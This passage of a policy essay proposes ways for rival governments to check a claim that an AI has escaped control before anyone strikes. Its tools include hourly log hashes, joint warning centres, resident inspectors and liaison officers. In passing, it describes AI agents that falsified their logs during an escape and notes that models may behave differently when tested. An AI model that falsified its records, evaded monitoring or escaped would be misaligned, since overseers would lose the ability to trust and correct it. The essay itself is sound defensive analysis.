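A containment strike may destroy the evidence that would justify it. OpenAI could preserve its compromised server's storage before rebuilding anything, but a missile strike would not allow that, and each government could then claim that the lost records would have proved it right. Even a gentler response makes checking harder. OpenAI, for example, locked away the model that outsiders would have liked to question. The acting state should therefore copy what it can before it strikes, although copying the AI itself would be reckless.

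Cryptography offers a cheap defence against one kind of forgery. A computer can reduce a log of any size to a short number, called a hash, which works like a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the log produces a different number, and nobody can reconstruct the log from it. A laboratory could send its rival the hash of its logs every hour in peacetime. If an AI later escaped, the laboratory could release the relevant hours, and the rival could confirm within seconds that nobody had rewritten them since. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so a year of hourly hashes would come to

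24 × 365 × 32 = 280,320 bytes,

which is less than a typical photograph.

A hash cannot show that a log was true when the laboratory recorded it, and the agents at OpenAI were falsifying their logs as they went along. But a government that wanted to blame an innocent AI would have to start writing false logs before the attack and keep them consistent with everything its victims recorded, which would be considerably harder than inventing a story afterwards.

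Governments could also compare their records much as the two companies did. Each would list the stolen keys, server addresses and storage accounts it had found. Established cryptographic methods could then reveal which entries appeared on both lists while keeping the rest secret. Several matches would show that both governments were looking at the same intruder, but not who had sent it.

### The centre that never opened

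Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement in Moscow on 4 June 2000 to set up a permanent centre where their countries could check alarming information together, according to the White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000). American and Russian officers would staff the Joint Data Exchange Center around the clock, in the two militaries' first permanent joint operation. Its model was a temporary centre in Colorado Springs, where officers from both countries had worked together over the New Year of 2000 in case computer faults caused a false alarm. The new centre was to cost $7 million and occupy a renovated schoolhouse north of Moscow by June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

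The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), printed in Public Papers of the Presidents, called for each country to report the launches its warning system detected, in nearly real time if possible. A report on a ballistic missile would give the time and area of the launch, the general class of missile, its direction, and when and where it would land. It would not identify the satellite or radar that supplied the data. Officers at the center would also help to resolve ambiguous situations. During a containment strike, they could have confirmed that the missiles in the air matched a notice, but they would have had no information about the AI.

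The agreement did not allow construction to begin until the two governments had settled who would be liable for damage. A Pentagon official said in a 2001 news report, which Fox News (2015) carries under a later date, that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. American officials did not want to set a precedent. The project also lost momentum when a new US president took office. *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*, a study by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, described the centre as "currently non-operational", and it never opened. The agreement's initial ten-year term ended in 2010.

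The two governments could probably have settled the tax bill on a $7 million building, but neither seems to have cared enough once the immediate worry had passed. The temporary centre had a deadline that nobody could postpone, and it opened on time, but governments preparing for an AI escape won't have a known date to work towards.

Geoffrey Forden, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that the Moscow centre would have worked. He argued that Russian officers would not rely on American information when relations were tense, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own warning system. His objection is even stronger for an AI incident, because much of the evidence would come from the state under suspicion. It is weaker when each side brings records it collected independently, because neither then has to trust the other's data.

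### Inspectors, liaison officers and a neutral body

For 13 years from 1988, under a treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked that no banned missile left the gates. An AI can leave through a cable, so watching the gates of a data centre would not be enough. But resident inspectors could confirm that the staff had disconnected the cables and switched off the power.

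Having inspectors already in the country would help a host meet the sample agreement's two-hour deadline. Under the Moscow centre's agreement, papers for its American staff were to be requested at least 20 days in advance, and inspectors who needed that long to enter the country would miss the deadline. Laboratories would have reason to object that the inspectors might steal their secrets. To reduce that risk, the inspectors could live outside the laboratory's fence and enter only when somebody invoked the agreement, with access to the power and network rooms but not to the models.

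Each state would instead post liaison officers in the other's emergency centres. A Chinese officer in Washington could see whether the Americans seemed to be fighting a computer emergency or preparing for war, and could tell Beijing over a Chinese telephone line. Similar arrangements have survived great strain. During the Cold War, Western and Soviet liaison missions toured each other's parts of Germany and watched for signs of an attack. They continued after a Soviet sentry shot and killed an American officer, Arthur Nicholson, in 1985. However, the host can decide which rooms a liaison officer enters, and a government planning a first strike could stage a convincing emergency in one of them. The officer's government would also learn something if the host suddenly asked the officer to leave.

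A neutral technical body could be more credible than either government, but it would be slower and would probably answer a narrower question. In 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. It took about three weeks and did not say who was responsible, and Russia kept denying involvement. An equivalent body for AI might confirm that a particular model had attacked a particular network without establishing whether anyone had ordered the attack.

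Such a body would also need cooperation from the companies it investigated. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this. Finding them would still be difficult, because most people who understand the strongest models work for American or Chinese companies.

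### What AI verification can show today

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns a different promise, usually that a country will follow certain rules when it trains or widely deploys a powerful model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six approaches that could back each other up. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through protected channels for whistle-blowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

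These methods could help a little with a containment claim. Chip monitoring might show that a large job had kept running after its operators said they had ordered it to stop. It could not show whether they had given that order, or whether copies were running on unmonitored chips. Unlike a rule about training, which mostly concerns how much computing a country used and for what, a claim of lost control concerns what people told a program to do, and a meter on a chip cannot measure that.

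Detecting an escape still depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside validation, as Somani and colleagues found in 2025. They also warned that a model may behave differently during tests. The inquiry at OpenAI is probably the best demonstration so far that outsiders can check a claim that an AI is out of control, but the company cooperated and the inquiry succeeded weeks after the danger had passed.

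A host can show that it controls its model much more easily than it can show that it has lost control. To show control, it can switch the model off while inspectors watch, which takes minutes and reveals few secrets, though it would not prove that no copy had escaped. To show loss of control, it could invite witnesses to watch its engineers try to stop the model and fail, but the engineers could have disabled the switch themselves. A sensible rule would therefore be to ask the host to show that it still has control before asking anyone to prove that it doesn't.

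### Checks that have to exist beforehand

Some of these checks depend on when they begin, and others need people, equipment or permission that no government could arrange in an hour. At a minimum, the two sides would need to have the following in place before an AI escapes:

- **Hourly hashes of the logs at major laboratories.** A hash that a laboratory sends only after a strike proves nothing about what happened before the strike.
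- **A second copy of the logs, away from the data centre.** It should be on storage that the AI cannot alter, since both a missile and a clever program could destroy the original.
- **Inspectors and liaison officers who are already in the country.** They need visas, interpreters, secure telephones and codes that their own governments will recognise.
- **Named people at each large AI company.** They should be able to compare stolen keys and server addresses with a foreign counterpart at any hour. OpenAI and Hugging Face could perhaps have made their match on 17 July, when they were already in contact, if either had known what to ask.
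- **Computers and models for the analysis.** Each side should have tested its own and made sure that safeguards won't block the work.
- **A written test for loss of control.** Otherwise the engineers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the AI had escaped.
- **Signed terms on secrecy, taxes and liability.** These helped to stop the Moscow centre in peacetime and would be no easier to negotiate during an emergency.

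With all of this in place, a rival might learn within the first half hour that the logs match hashes it already holds, that its own officer believes the emergency is real, and that the inspectors saw the building still running after the shutdown deadline. None of this would prove that the AI had acted alone, but it would give the rival's leaders some reason to wait for the engineers. The hashes are the best place to start because they cost almost nothing, reveal very little, and could be sent by either government without the other's agreement.
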